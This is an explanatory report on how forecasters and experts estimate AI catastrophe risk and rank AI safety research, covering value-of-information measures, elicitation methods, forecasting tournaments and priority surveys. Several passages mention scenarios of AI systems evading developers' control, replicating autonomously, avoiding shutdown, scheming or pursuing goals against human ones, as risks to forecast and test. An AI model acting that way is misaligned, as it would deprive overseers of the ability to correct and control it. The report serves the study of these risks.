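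It is unsurprising that the platform questions did not do best, since people choose them because they are interesting or important in themselves, rather than for what they reveal about extinction.

The sample was also small, with seven or eight superforecasters per question. The warning-shot question ranked second overall, with an average POM VOI of 3.55%, but most of that came from one forecaster. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and thought it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which gives a POM VOI of 25%. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. The top-scoring question also ranked first because of one forecaster's strong opinion. No difference between individual questions in the main survey was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

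A separate group of 11 experts, who were much more worried about AI, gave quite different answers. Their top question, with a POM VOI of 14.7%, was whether the world will still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks) in 2070. The same question had a POM VOI of 0.37% for the superforecasters, and on average a "yes" made them slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all. A question's POM VOI therefore depends on whose beliefs are used, and a funder who uses these scores has to decide whose to rely on.

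All these scores also depend on people correctly predicting how they would change their minds. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with co-authors from FRI, looked at actual changes in belief instead. It gave eight AI models 293 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on real events. For each one, the model had to propose a smaller question that would be answered within a set 30-day period. *CruxBench* then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before the answer became known with the average in the 24 hours after.

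The best model's questions moved the market by 0.016 bits on average, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen moment and 0.129 for the best moment in hindsight. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Dai and colleagues used past events, so they could not test the newest models, whose training data might have included the answers.

The exact wording of a question mattered a lot. One market was about whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model proposed asking whether French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved by 0.135 bits when police arrested two suspects, but by only 0.002 bits when the charges followed four days later. The thresholds in FRI's questions about AI could matter just as much, but nobody can check them in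 a similar way yet, because that would require observing how people react to an event in 2030 or 2050.

### Which questions would settle an argument?

A question can be informative for two people without bringing them any closer together. FRI's researchers use a second measure for this, the value of discrimination (VOD), which is the amount by which an answer should reduce a disagreement:

VOD = D − [P(c) × D_yes + P(not c) × D_no]

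D is the current disagreement about U, measured by KL divergence in both directions. D_yes and D_no are the disagreements that would remain after each answer. The two people may also disagree about P(c), so the formula combines their estimates by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

Suppose an expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 2%. The expert thinks there is a 60% chance that an AI system will evade its developers' control by 2030, and would change their estimate of catastrophic risk to 30% if this happened and 5% if it didn't. The sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance, and would change their estimate to 20% if it happened and about 1% if it didn't. Their disagreement would shrink from 18 percentage points to 10 after a "yes" and about 4 after a "no". The VOD is 86% of their original disagreement.

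Now suppose both think the event is 50% likely. Learning whether it happened would move the expert to 30% or 10%, and the sceptic to 3% or 1%. They both learn something, but the VOD is slightly negative. Under this formula, whenever two people agree on how likely an event is, learning whether it happened can't be expected to reduce their disagreement, however much it tells each of them.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues searched for questions with a high VOD through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven domain experts concerned about AI spent eight weeks on the project in 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median estimate of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the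 sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the concerned participants. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the sceptics' and the concerned group's risk estimates by 2030, or roughly 1 percentage point out of 20. A question that mattered to both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of danger, while the concerned group would be somewhat reassured if several more years passed without one. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities are often debated, but they were not very useful for narrowing the disagreement.

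The best questions mostly differed between the two groups. For the concerned experts, they were about alignment and alignment research, and for the sceptics, they were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Research that settled one group's doubts would therefore often not change the other group's views.

The groups disagreed less about the long run. The median forecast in the concerned group was a 40% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years, compared with 30% among the sceptics. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. Questions that resolve by 2030 are unlikely to settle this disagreement, because it concerns the next four centuries.

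Participants in other adversarial collaborations have also found it hard to say whether they changed their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 survey of scholars, reports that about 34% described some change in belief, 24% described none, and about 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### An informative question can be useless for a decision

POM VOI and VOD are about beliefs, but a funder has to choose between grants. Suppose a funder puts the risk of an AI disaster at 10% and can afford one of two $2 million grants. Grant A would fund a monitor and is expected to remove 2% of that risk, or 20 basis points. Grant B would fund a better training method and is expected to remove 1%, or 10 basis points.

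The funder could find out the answer to question c from the worked example, which has a POM VOI of 13.6%, or whether AI developers will install outside monitors, which the funder thinks is 50% likely. Grant A removes 4% of the risk if they install monitors and none otherwise. Without a grant, the risk is 10% either way, so the question about monitors has a POM VOI of zero.

| What the funder learns | Risk without a grant | Grant A removes | Grant B removes |
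|---|---|---|---|
| c happens (20%) | 30% | 60 basis points | 30 basis points |
| c does not happen (80%) | 5% | 10 basis points | 5 basis points |
| Developers will install monitors (50%) | 10% | 40 basis points | 10 basis points |
| Developers won't install monitors (50%) | 10% | 0 basis points | 10 basis points |

Grant A is better whether or not c happens, so learning about c is worth nothing to this funder. Learning whether developers will install monitors is worth 5 basis points, because the funder can switch to grant B if they won't. With that information, the funder expects to remove 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25 basis points instead of 20.

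Learning about c could matter if the funder had other options. Suppose it could also spend the $2 million on pandemic prevention, which would remove 15 basis points of an equally bad risk whatever happens with AI. It would still choose A if it had to decide now, but it would switch to pandemic prevention if it learned that c would not happen. Learning about c would then be worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 basis points. Questions about the overall size of the risk from AI are therefore most useful to someone choosing between AI safety and another cause. Someone choosing among AI safety projects may benefit more from asking whether a particular project will work.

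Barrett's approach can express these gains in dollars. Grant A removes 20 basis points on average for $2 million, or $100,000 per basis point. At that rate, 25 basis points would cost $2.5 million, so the funder should pay up to $500,000 to learn what developers will do. This calculation divides the average cost by the average reduction. Barrett's formula instead averages the ratio across cases, which would mean dividing by zero here because grant A removes nothing if developers refuse to install monitors.

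To combine the two approaches, forecasters would have to estimate the risk with and without each grant, under each possible answer. For one question and two grants, that takes seven probabilities instead of the three that FRI asked for, as well as the cost of each grant. The estimates would also have to be precise enough to distinguish a 10% risk from a 9.8% risk, so it may be easier to ask forecasters directly what share of the risk a grant would remove.

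*About FRI* lists conditional forecasts of policies among the Forecasting Research Institute's current work, and McCaslin and colleagues describe a later stage of forecasting in which experts and skilled forecasters predict which policies would reduce risk most and what they would cost. But the extra questions would take up a lot of experts' time. In the conditional trees project, experts were willing to be interviewed but much less keen to judge the resulting questions. When McCaslin and colleagues wanted forecasts for all 16 combinations of answers to four questions, they asked only the superforecasters. Estimating the risk for each combination under each of two possible grants, and under no grant, would require 48 estimates.

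## How are expert judgements turned into usable probabilities?

Experts' time is scarce, and many experts are too sure of their own estimates. A structured elicitation follows a fixed procedure, so anyone who doubts the final number can trace how it was produced.

### Asking the question

Suppose the funder from the earlier example wants to know whether AI developers will install its monitor. The analyst first has to define a quantity that somebody could later look up, such as how many of ten named companies will state in their safety documents, by the end of 2028, that they run an outside monitor on their coding agents. Asking only whether developers will adopt the monitor would be too vague. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off in choosing questions. Those with clear answers in the near future may have little bearing on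 a catastrophe, while the most relevant ones may take decades to resolve. They recommend asking some of each.

The analyst then chooses the experts. Here they might be engineers who deploy coding agents, security specialists, and a few people with good forecasting records, but not the team applying for the grant.

Next, the experts train by answering practice questions. They may find, for example, that their 90% ranges contained the truth only six times in ten. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also want people to practise judging probabilities below 1%, using simulated worlds. Estimates this small depend heavily on how the analyst asks for them. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, members of the public in one survey who answered in odds ("1 in so many") put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than those who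 answered in percentages. An employee of the institute guessed that the effect would be smaller among experienced forecasters.

For an uncertain quantity, the analyst asks each expert for quantiles, usually 5%, 50% and 95%. For example, an expert who answers 1, 3 and 7 companies thinks there is a 5% chance the true number is below 1, an even chance it is below 3, and a 5% chance it is above 7. For a yes-or-no event, a single probability is enough.

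The experts first answer privately, so that nobody follows the most senior person. They then see each other's numbers and reasons, and may learn that one of them misread the question or knows that two of the companies have already signed contracts for a monitor. Everyone then revises their answers privately, and the analyst combines them.

### Turning a range into a distribution

Suppose an expert is 90% confident that the monitor would remove between 1 and 10 basis points of risk. The funder needs an average to calculate expected value, but the midpoint of 5.5 is a poor choice if the expert thinks in multiples, so that 1 and 10 differ from the best guess by the same factor. A lognormal distribution suits this way of thinking because the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal, bell-shaped curve.

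The natural logarithms of 1 and 10 are 0 and 2.303, so the curve is centred on μ = 1.151. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, which gives a standard deviation of σ = 2.303 / (2 × 1.645) = 0.700. The median and mean of the original quantity are then:

median = e^μ = 3.16

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = e^1.396 = 4.04

The mean is higher than the median because a few very large values pull it up. The gap grows quickly as the range widens. If the expert had said 0.1 to 100 basis points, the median would still be 3.16, but the mean would be about 29. An expert who is less sure can therefore make the same grant look seven times as valuable. The shape of the distribution also matters, and the analyst often chooses it. A flat distribution with a 90% interval of 1 to 10 has a mean of 5.5 instead of 4.

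### Combining 1% and 50%

Suppose two experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1% and 50%. The arithmetic mean is 25.5%. An analyst can also take the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds here are 1/99 and 1, so their geometric mean is about 0.1005, which converts back to a probability of 0.1005 / 1.1005, or 9.1%.

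A grant that would remove 2% of the risk is worth 51 basis points on the first average and 18 on the second. The choice of average can matter even more with real data. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, pooled 163 forecasts of extinction caused by AI from a 2022 tournament. The arithmetic mean was a risk of 0.12% per year, about 22 times the figure from the geometric mean of odds. Grilo had to leave out seven forecasts of exactly zero because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero.

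The arithmetic mean suits a funder who thinks that one of the two experts is right but doesn't know which. One argument for the geometric mean is that, unlike the arithmetic mean, it gives the same result whether the analyst combines the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both experts see a lab accident that they consider ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Their probabilities rise to 9.2% and 90.9%, which average 50%. If the analyst had averaged them first and then updated the 25.5%, the result would be 77%. One reply is that the accident is also evidence about which expert to trust, and a simple average of the updated forecasts doesn't account for this. Many forecasting projects use the median, which a few extreme answers barely change.

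The method used to combine experts' ranges also matters. If one expert says 1 to 2 and another says 9 to 10, averaging their quantiles gives 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. Averaging their distributions keeps both possibilities, with half of the probability near each expert's range.

### Four protocols

The best-known protocols differ mainly in how the experts interact and who produces the final answer.

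| Protocol | How experts interact | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymously, in rounds, with a summary of answers and reasons after each | Median or average of the last round |
| SHELF | Private judgements, then a discussion led by a facilitator | One distribution that the group agrees on |
| IDEA | Private estimates, then discussion, then private revision | Average of the revised estimates |
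| Cooke's classical model | Little or none needed | Average weighted by each expert's score on test questions |

Delphi's anonymity makes it easier to disagree with famous colleagues, and the method works for large groups; one Delphi study asked 272 experts about AI safety research. SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework) relies much more on conversation. Its experts agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion. The discussion provides reasons for the result, but a forceful participant may have too much influence. IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") keeps the discussion but does not require agreement.

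The simplest way to combine experts' answers is to weight them equally. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an argument by Bolger and Rowe that any other weights are uncertain. The risk researcher Roger Cooke instead thinks analysts should test experts before relying on them.

### Weighting experts by a test

In Cooke's model, experts answer "seed" questions from their own field whose answers are known to the analyst but not to them. Each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into those bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

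The calibration score is the p-value of a statistical test of whether they do. With N questions, s for the share of true answers that fell into each bin and p for the share that should have, the test statistic is:

2N × sum over the bins of [s × ln(s/p)]

The analyst compares this with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to get a calibration score. A score near 1 means the expert's results are consistent with good calibration, and a score near 0 means a well-calibrated expert would rarely do so badly. Experts who give narrower ranges get a higher score on a separate measure, called information. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the analyst can exclude anyone whose calibration score is below a cut-off.

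Suppose Anna and Carl each answer ten seed questions. Anna gives wide ranges, and one true answer falls outside them. Carl gives narrower ranges and has twice Anna's information score, but four true answers fall outside his ranges. The last column shows what would happen if Carl missed two more.

| | Anna | Carl | Carl with two more misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each bin | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
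| Calibration | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Information | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| Carl's share of the weight | | 23% | 0.5% |

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 40% chance that at least half of the companies will install monitors, and Carl thinks there is a 10% chance. Equal weights give a combined probability of 25%, and Cooke's weights give 33%. If Carl had two more misses, he would have almost no influence and the combined probability would be about 40%.

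Two questions out of ten can therefore decide whether an expert counts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation* also cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) deals with seed questions that are about the same thing. An expert who is wrong about one will probably be wrong about the others, so ten questions may provide only as much evidence as five independent ones. Critics also object that the calibration score is not a "proper" scoring rule, meaning one that always gives people their best expected score for reporting what they really believe.

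### Does weighting beat a simple average?

Performance weights have done better than equal weights in most comparisons, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 questions. The baseline was the plain average of the experts' medians. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved on this baseline by 46%, and adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. About 70% of the gain therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them as distributions, without using the test scores. An earlier version of the analysis (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reported improvements of 29% and 58%. On those figures, the weights accounted for half of the gain.

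Some of the older evidence is weaker. Cooke and a colleague compared the two kinds of weights in 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that they judged the results on the same seed questions that had set the weights, and by the same score, the product of calibration and information. Other researchers have since set the weights on some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment*, in Resources, reports that performance weights also did better in this kind of test, across 62 studies. This answers the objection about reusing questions, but the test still used the combined score.

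Good seed questions are hard to find for AI safety. An engineer may be well calibrated about next year's test scores but wrong about whether a monitor would prevent a catastrophe.

### SaferAI's risk models

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, uses the IDEA protocol to estimate how much language models add to existing dangers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and have applied it mainly to cyberattacks. They first choose a scenario, defined by an attacker, a target and a type of attack. They then split the risk into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They further break down the probability of success by the steps of the attack.

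Suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year. Each attempt must pass three steps, with success probabilities of 80%, 50% and 25%, so 10% of attempts succeed. If each of the 50 successful attacks does $2 million of damage, the total is $100 million a year. SaferAI's researchers estimate this baseline, the risk without AI, mostly from historical rates and incident reports, and have a specialist review it. To test the review, they gave one reviewer 12 probabilities, including three they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three.

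The experts mainly estimate how AI changes the baseline. The researchers choose about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark and ask, for each task, what a factor's value would be if this were the hardest task the attackers' model could solve. In the example, the experts might say that a model able to solve the fourth task would raise the probability of the last step from 25% to 50%, which doubles the annual damage to $200 million. For each answer, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

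Murray and colleagues turn the experts' answers into distributions and combine them by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, they draw the values for all the factors from a single expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together. But they don't model every connection between the factors. If a higher success rate attracted another 50 groups, the damage in the example would be $300 million instead of $200 million. They also warn that the method probably underestimates the total risk when rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the harm.

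Collecting the estimates is slow. A model with 20 factors and five levels of difficulty needs 100 estimates, each with four numbers, and the experts make them twice. The researchers save time by skipping some factors that AI could hardly change, such as steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, but one model can still take an expert up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI has therefore tried having a language model make the estimates, instructing it to play five different cybersecurity specialists. Its estimates followed the same trend as those of one of two groups of human experts, which is encouraging but does not show that either set of estimates was accurate.

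### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If experts share their reasons and still disagree, the analyst has to decide whom to believe. FRI ran into this problem in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists from June to October 2022. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, wrote down their reasons, and could win money for persuading others.

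A summary by Hadshar and FRI reports median forecasts of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from AI by 2100. Catastrophe means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

After four months of debate, neither side had materially changed the other's views, as Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They suggest that people look for confirming evidence when they are unlikely to face embarrassing feedback on their accuracy. Participants suggested more practical reasons in the comments on FRI's announcement, such as slow written exchanges and large, mostly anonymous teams. According to another comment, 51% of the experts dropped out,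 compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Superforecasters and experts disagreed about more than how soon advanced AI would arrive. When participants in a follow-up survey assumed that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk by 2100 rose to 1% and the experts' to 6%.

The gap might not matter for some decisions. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among catastrophic risks. A funder making that choice would get similar advice from either group, although the groups' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of eight.

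Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so FRI used a substitute called reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what other forecasters would say, and earned more if they came close. The idea is that when people can't collude and expect the others to think hard, the best way to predict their answers is to look for the truth. The best predictors gave lower risks of extinction from AI, with medians of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts. But that group included only five AI experts. The superforecasters' higher scores also came from predicting each other, perhaps only because they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts.

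By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across four such milestones, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. This is a reason not to defer to superforecasters on the speed of AI progress, but the four results are closely related and could reflect a single mistake.

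Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing between the groups did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than simply predicting that nothing would change, and even the median was no more accurate than predicting that current trends would continue.

Short-run accuracy also didn't show whose long-run estimates to believe, as the institute found correlations close to zero between participants' scores on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. An analyst who used the 38 questions as seed questions in Cooke's method would have had little reason to raise or lower the combined risk estimate.

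### Language models as forecasters

Language models can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired, and on short-run questions they are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). A year earlier they had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system. The choice of systems also mattered, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question.

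Other contests have had similar results. In September 2026, AI systems took first and second place in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically level with superforecasters. That comparison is less direct, because the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

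But a funder needs to know how a grant would change the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") when FRI tested them about a year earlier. Causal questions are harder still. For example, AI developers might install monitors because they have just had a serious accident. A forecaster could then correctly associate monitors with higher risk even if monitors reduce it. FRI is testing causal forecasts in a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

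AI forecasters, like human ones, tend to underestimate AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, and it did.

These contests provide almost no evidence about forecasts for the year 2100, because their questions resolve within months. Astral Codex Ten mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but the forecasters in it were people. A language model's estimate of extinction risk may not even be independent, because the model has probably learned from much of the published writing on AI risk, possibly including the tournament's results. Its answer may therefore partly repeat the estimates the analyst wanted to check.

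## Which AI safety research do experts rate most highly?

In early 2025, experts who rated areas of technical research put tests for dangerous capabilities and the monitoring of AI agents near the top, and the mathematical theory of deep learning at the bottom. A year later, attendees at a meeting of leaders in the field chose the kinds of work that most needed more resources, and technical safety research came tenth out of 14. These results are compatible because different people were answering different questions. Neither group estimated how much harm a given sum would prevent, which is what a funder would most like to know.

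### Testing and monitoring above theory

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers, mainly authors of important papers in each area, and 53 replied between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents picked the broad categories they knew about, then rated the areas within them. A rating ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) with two statements:

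- Importance: solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage).
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra funding over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

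| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
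| 5 | Tests for cyberattack capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 74 | Why oversized networks still learn general rules | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Built-in biases of training algorithms | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | The mathematics of how training finds good solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

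The top-ranked area owes its place to ratings from three or four people. If one of its three importance raters had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", it would have dropped to sixth. If that person had skipped the question, the area would not have been ranked, because O'Brien and colleagues excluded every area with fewer than three ratings on either scale. That rule removed 29 areas, including everything on fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research.

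The results for monitoring agents and finding hidden capabilities are better supported, because they had nine and sixteen raters and were both among the five areas where raters agreed most. Their order relative to each other still means little. Their promise scores differ by only 1.1 points and have standard errors of about 1.4 and 0.8, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 if the errors are independent. A funder considering the monitor from the earlier example could reasonably conclude that specialists think well of this kind of work, but couldn't tell from the ratings whether this team deserves $2 million.

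In other areas, the experts disagreed seriously, which the average doesn't show. Twelve people rated the tractability of building AI systems that can be formally verified, and their average was 3.33, a little above neutral. But the variance was 2.97, where an even split between 1s and 5s would give about 4. Evidently some thought $10 million would achieve a lot and others thought it would achieve almost nothing.

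O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own subjects, as one would expect, because the survey was anonymous. Not everyone can have done so, since the three people who put deep learning theory at the bottom had chosen it as a category they knew.

The $10 million budget in the tractability question also affects the ranking. Controlling who can access a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, which put it 44th. Raters may have thought the problem was hopeless, or just that $10 million was too little. The difference matters to Coefficient Giving, which gave $160 million to a single organisation.

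How highly experts rate interpretability depends on which part of it they are rating. It accounted for 35% of the safety papers in Silva's count, and the 17 people interviewed for *What should AI safety be trying to achieve* were most excited about interpretability, black-box evaluations (tests based only on a model's behaviour) and governance research. In O'Brien and colleagues' ranking, checking whether interpretability methods work came 13th, while tracing individual features and circuits inside a model came 60th.

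O'Brien and colleagues call their results directional and warn that they go out of date quickly. Respondents suggested 16 research directions that were missing from the list. New kinds of reasoning model appeared as the survey was closing, and the answers are now nearly two years old.

Some experts prefer to agree on a list of research priorities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* went through several rounds of comments from conference participants to identify points of broad agreement. This gives funders a list that many researchers accept, but it can't show how strongly they disagree about which item should come first.

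### Importance and cost-effectiveness pull apart

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked about 68 specific projects for protecting AI systems and defending against attacks that use them. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society rated importance at a workshop. Seven others estimated the effort each project would take. Two researchers then searched for existing efforts on each project, and the team combined the three inputs:

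cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Only one project ranked in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness: protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and their systems.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 (1st) | 0.18 |
| Rules for what AI agents may access and do | 46.00 (3rd) | 0.03 |
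| Hardware that protects models while they run | 42.73 (4th) | 0.02 |
| Protocols for security audits | 36.83 (8th) | 1.74 (2nd) |
| Specifications for top-level red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 (3rd) |
| Shared library of AI security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 (1st) |

The library ranked first on cost-effectiveness, although its importance score was less than a fifth of the highest. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives effort multiplied by the crowding term, which is about 4 for the library and roughly 2,000 for protective hardware. The library looks cost-effective because it is easy and few people are working on it.

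The crowding term assumes that everyone working on a project gets an equal share of the credit. With nine existing teams, a tenth gets one tenth of the value. This gives the average return, but a funder needs the marginal return. The tenth team adds nothing if the first will solve the problem anyway, but it might add as much as the first if the problem needs ten teams. Gekker and colleagues also acknowledge that they could have missed confidential work in companies and governments, which would make some projects look more neglected than they are.

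The importance scores are also unusual. Participants rated projects from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the descriptions in the scoring guide. This makes sense because one project can be far more valuable than another and some projects can do harm, but it gives a lot of influence to anyone who awards a 5. A project that everybody rates 4 gets an average of 10, while one that half the panel rates 5 and the other half rates 2 gets 50. On the original scale, the first project would have averaged 4 and the second 3.5.

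The national deterrence strategy had the highest importance score, 46.89, which is only possible if nine people rated it and four of them gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, it would have fallen to seventh place.

Gekker and colleagues also disclose a conflict of interest. Three of them, including Gekker, work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments, and its researchers helped design the workshop. Audits and red-teaming came second and third for cost-effectiveness. RAND, the research institute that co-led the project, had independent reviewers look for signs of bias, and the scores came from the outside experts. Still, a funder may want a second opinion on the audit and red-teaming projects.

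### How much would mitigation help?

The largest of the four surveys, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covered risks rather than research. It was an anonymous, three-round Delphi study with 272 experts, run from September to November 2025. The experts considered 24 risks and, for each one they knew about, divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy, between 2025 and 2030.

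They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures specific to AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
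| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition to build AI quickly | 17% | 7% |

Mitigation would therefore remove about two fifths to three fifths of each of these risks. For dangerous capabilities, the reduction is roughly 950 basis points, 95 times what the funder in the earlier example expected from a monitor that every leading developer had installed. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%, and environmental harm and inequality also stayed above 10%.

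The survey doesn't show how much of the 950 basis points safety research could deliver, because the experts were imagining everything that companies and governments might do, including new laws. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, so different experts may have pictured quite different policies. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. For some risks, research on AI models may not be the main remedy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's own summary, suggests competition policy and labour protections for problems caused by market concentration or the replacement of workers.

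It is also unclear why mitigation took the most points off risks that started high. Those risks may be easier to reduce, or they may simply have had more room to fall. A basis point also has a different value in this survey than in the monitor example, because the disaster in that example would kill 100 million people, while a $100 billion loss with no deaths would count in this survey.

### Technical research in tenth place

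In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for people who work on extinction-level risks, surveyed the attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Respondents could choose up to three kinds of work that should get significantly more resources. The leading answers included advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research.

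About nine of the 58 attendees who answered chose technical research. If everyone had used all three choices at random, about 12 people (21%) would have chosen each option, so technical research did somewhat worse than chance. But this is weak evidence of how valuable the attendees think it is, because someone who considers technical research essential and already well funded would have had good reason to choose something else.

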